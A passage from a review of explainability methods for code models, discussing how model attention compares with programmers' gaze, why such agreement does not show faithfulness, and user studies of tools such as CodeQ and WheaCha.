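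The study's human baseline has limited use. It compares how long people looked at each token with how often they looked at it, and the two agreed for every method. Both measures come from the same person's eye movements, so they can't show how well one programmer's attention matches another's. *Where to Look When Repairing Code?* (2023) provides that comparison for program repair. The attention of two neural repair models had correlations of 0.35 and 0.44 with that of developers, while developers had a correlation of 0.56 with one another. The higher model score is therefore fairly close to the level of agreement between developers, though far from a perfect 1.

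For code generation, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, asked which words in a task description matter. Two experienced programmers marked the important words in 1,138 descriptions, on average 7 of about 30 per description. To measure the agreement between the two, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

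Here $p_o$ is the share of words on which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two people who each mark 7 of 30 words at random would agree on about 64% of the words, mostly because both leave the same words unmarked. A kappa of 0.72, which the programmers reached on most of one benchmark, would then mean agreeing on about 90% of them. The same random marking would produce a Jaccard similarity of 0.14, nearly twice CodeQ's score for completions, so comparing such scores between studies would be misleading.

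Kou and colleagues calculated the attention of six models, again including GPT-4, in up to twelve ways. The models' attention consistently differed from the programmers', though methods that change the input came closer than those based on gradients or attention weights. They then examined 211 incorrect programs and found that five patterns of attention could explain 27% of the errors, which may help with debugging.

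Other comparisons found more agreement. In *Follow-up Attention* (2022), neural models attended to similar parts of the code as 25 developers answering questions about it. The models' answers were still less accurate, so attending to the right code is evidently not enough to answer correctly. *Towards Generation of Visual Attention Map for Source Code* (2019) also reports moderate agreement, with an AUC of 0.85 (guessing scores 0.5), but its gaze data came from one person who was not an expert programmer.

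The mixed results depend partly on the task and partly on how researchers measure the model's focus. Li and colleagues suggest that SHAP may be the wrong tool for summaries, that measuring focus may require access to a model's internals, or that models and people reason differently. Gaze is also an imperfect measure of importance. A programmer may spend a long time on a confusing line that adds nothing to the summary but only glance at the method's name. Gaze and SHAP values could therefore disagree even if the programmer and the model used the same information.

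#### Why agreement does not establish faithfulness

High agreement would be evidence that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the model. One could get perfect overlap without running the model, by asking developers which code they would cite and presenting their answers as the explanation.

Researchers can also train a model's attention to resemble programmers' gaze, as *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* (2026) does with a neural network. The network's correlation with recorded gaze was 16%, 64% and 467% higher than an earlier model's on three datasets. This is a sensible way to predict where people will look, but because the network was trained to produce the resemblance, the resemblance is not independent evidence of what its output depends on.

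Comparing explanations with human reasoning is more informative after a removal or replacement test has shown that the explanation describes the model correctly. A mismatch may then reveal a shortcut in the model. Without such a test, the mismatch could equally come from an error in the explanation method. Summary quality does not resolve this ambiguity either. In the study by Li and colleagues, closer agreement with human gaze was not associated with better summaries, although that check included only the cases with a significant correlation and so left out most of the data.

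### What people say they like

The CodeQ survey also asked for opinions. The figures are percentages of participants.

| Statement about CodeQ | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful for fine-tuning a model | 89 | 11 | 0 |
| Useful for interpreting outputs | 84 | 13 | 3 |
| Useful for inferring causal relationships | 81 | 11 | 8 |
| Useful for selecting training and test data | 68 | 21 | 11 |
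| Useful for debugging a model | 56 | 22 | 22 |
| Informative, completions | 78 | 22 | 0 |
| Informative, tests | 79 | 11 | 10 |
| Easy to read, completions | 52 | 27 | 21 |
| Easy to read, tests | 59 | 14 | 27 |

Participants found the charts informative but often hard to read. Their ratings of usefulness are predictions, because nobody in the survey used CodeQ to fine-tune or debug a model. Although 81% thought it useful for inferring causal relationships, their opinion doesn't establish that it identifies causes.

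The survey did not compare CodeQ with another explanation method. Khati and colleagues reply that the study was exploratory, and that several participants praised the categories and called token-level methods too fine-grained. They leave a formal comparison to future work. They accept that a test in a real workflow would need a working tool and its own experiment, and advise caution about claims that CodeQ helps developers at work. This is a reasonable position for a first study, but comments from people who saw only one method are weak evidence that they would prefer it to another. An easy control would be to show some participants a chart that belongs to a different prompt. If they found it nearly as informative, we could learn little from the ratings about the content of the explanations.

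An early study of WheaCha did include a baseline. The study, reported in the preprint that Wang and colleagues last revised in July 2022, tests an additional use of the fragments. When a model predicts a method's name, the system shows the training methods with the most similar fragments, on the assumption that the model learned the name from them. The baseline searches for training methods that are similar as a whole. For each approach, 32 data scientists reviewed four methods with five training examples each, and rated their agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

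| Statement | WheaCha | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The examples have a similar structure | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| The explanations are accurate | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| They give insight into how the model works | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| I would feel comfortable using the model with them | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| They help with debugging and improving the model | 3.6 | 1.5 |

Participants could see whether two methods looked alike, but they could not tell whether the model had learned from one how to name the other. Wang and colleagues had also told them beforehand that the technique finds the programs the model learned from. The high accuracy rating may therefore reflect that description as much as the participants' own judgment.

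Participants gave comfort a lower rating. In interviews, those who gave low scores said that even accurate explanations help little when a model seems to rely on almost random features of the text, and that they would still have to read the rest of the program themselves. These participants may have understood the explanation and drawn the right conclusion from it, so a low comfort score doesn't necessarily count against the explanation.

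### Whether people make better judgments

The 2023 version of the WheaCha paper reports a different study, which measured participants' judgments instead of their opinions. Participants had to identify faulty models, such as those trained on mislabeled data or those that had learned accidental patterns from biased data. They were far more accurate with WheaCha's explanations than with explanations from Sivand, counterfactual edits, Integrated Gradients or SHAP.

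This is better evidence than a rating because each judgment is right or wrong. It also partly tests faithfulness, since an explainer that always highlighted sensible code would make a faulty model look sound, and participants would do badly with it. Part of the advantage could still come from clearer presentation, because a short fragment is easier to judge than a ranking of every token.

False alarms matter as much as detected faults, because ordinary models also rely on odd fragments. For example, `swapped` alone can be enough for a model to predict `sort`. A participant who called every model with a strange fragment faulty would catch the faulty ones but also reject many ordinary ones. Most developers need to decide whether a particular warning about a function is correct, which is a different task from spotting a badly trained model. The closest evidence on judging warnings is the small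 Facebook study by Cito and colleagues, which had no comparison group without explanations.

Such a comparison should report correct and incorrect predictions separately. In an invented example, a detector classifies 80 of 100 functions correctly. Without explanations, developers accept 70 of the 80 correct verdicts and reject 12 of the 20 incorrect ones, so 82 of their decisions are right. With explanations, they accept 78 correct verdicts but reject only six incorrect ones. They now make 84 right decisions but catch half as many of the detector's mistakes. The explanations have mainly made them more trusting. If each missed mistake leaves a vulnerability in the program, the two extra right decisions don't make up for the six extra missed mistakes.

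Explanations can encourage this kind of trust even when the verdict is false. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) studies generated explanations of warnings from static analysis, which checks code without running it. In a preliminary study, some explanations presented false alarms as real vulnerabilities, and a few contradicted the analysis tool. The paper attributes this to explaining a snippet without the surrounding code. Participants in a later workshop valued a view of how data moves through the program but couldn't always tell how the written explanation related to that view.

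Respondents also complained about too much text, even after the tool's makers had shortened it. The most experienced respondent was more concerned about the number of warnings, and thought developers might not use the tool unless it helped them decide which warnings to deal with first. A study that shows participants one warning at a time, as the preliminary study did, would not reveal that problem.
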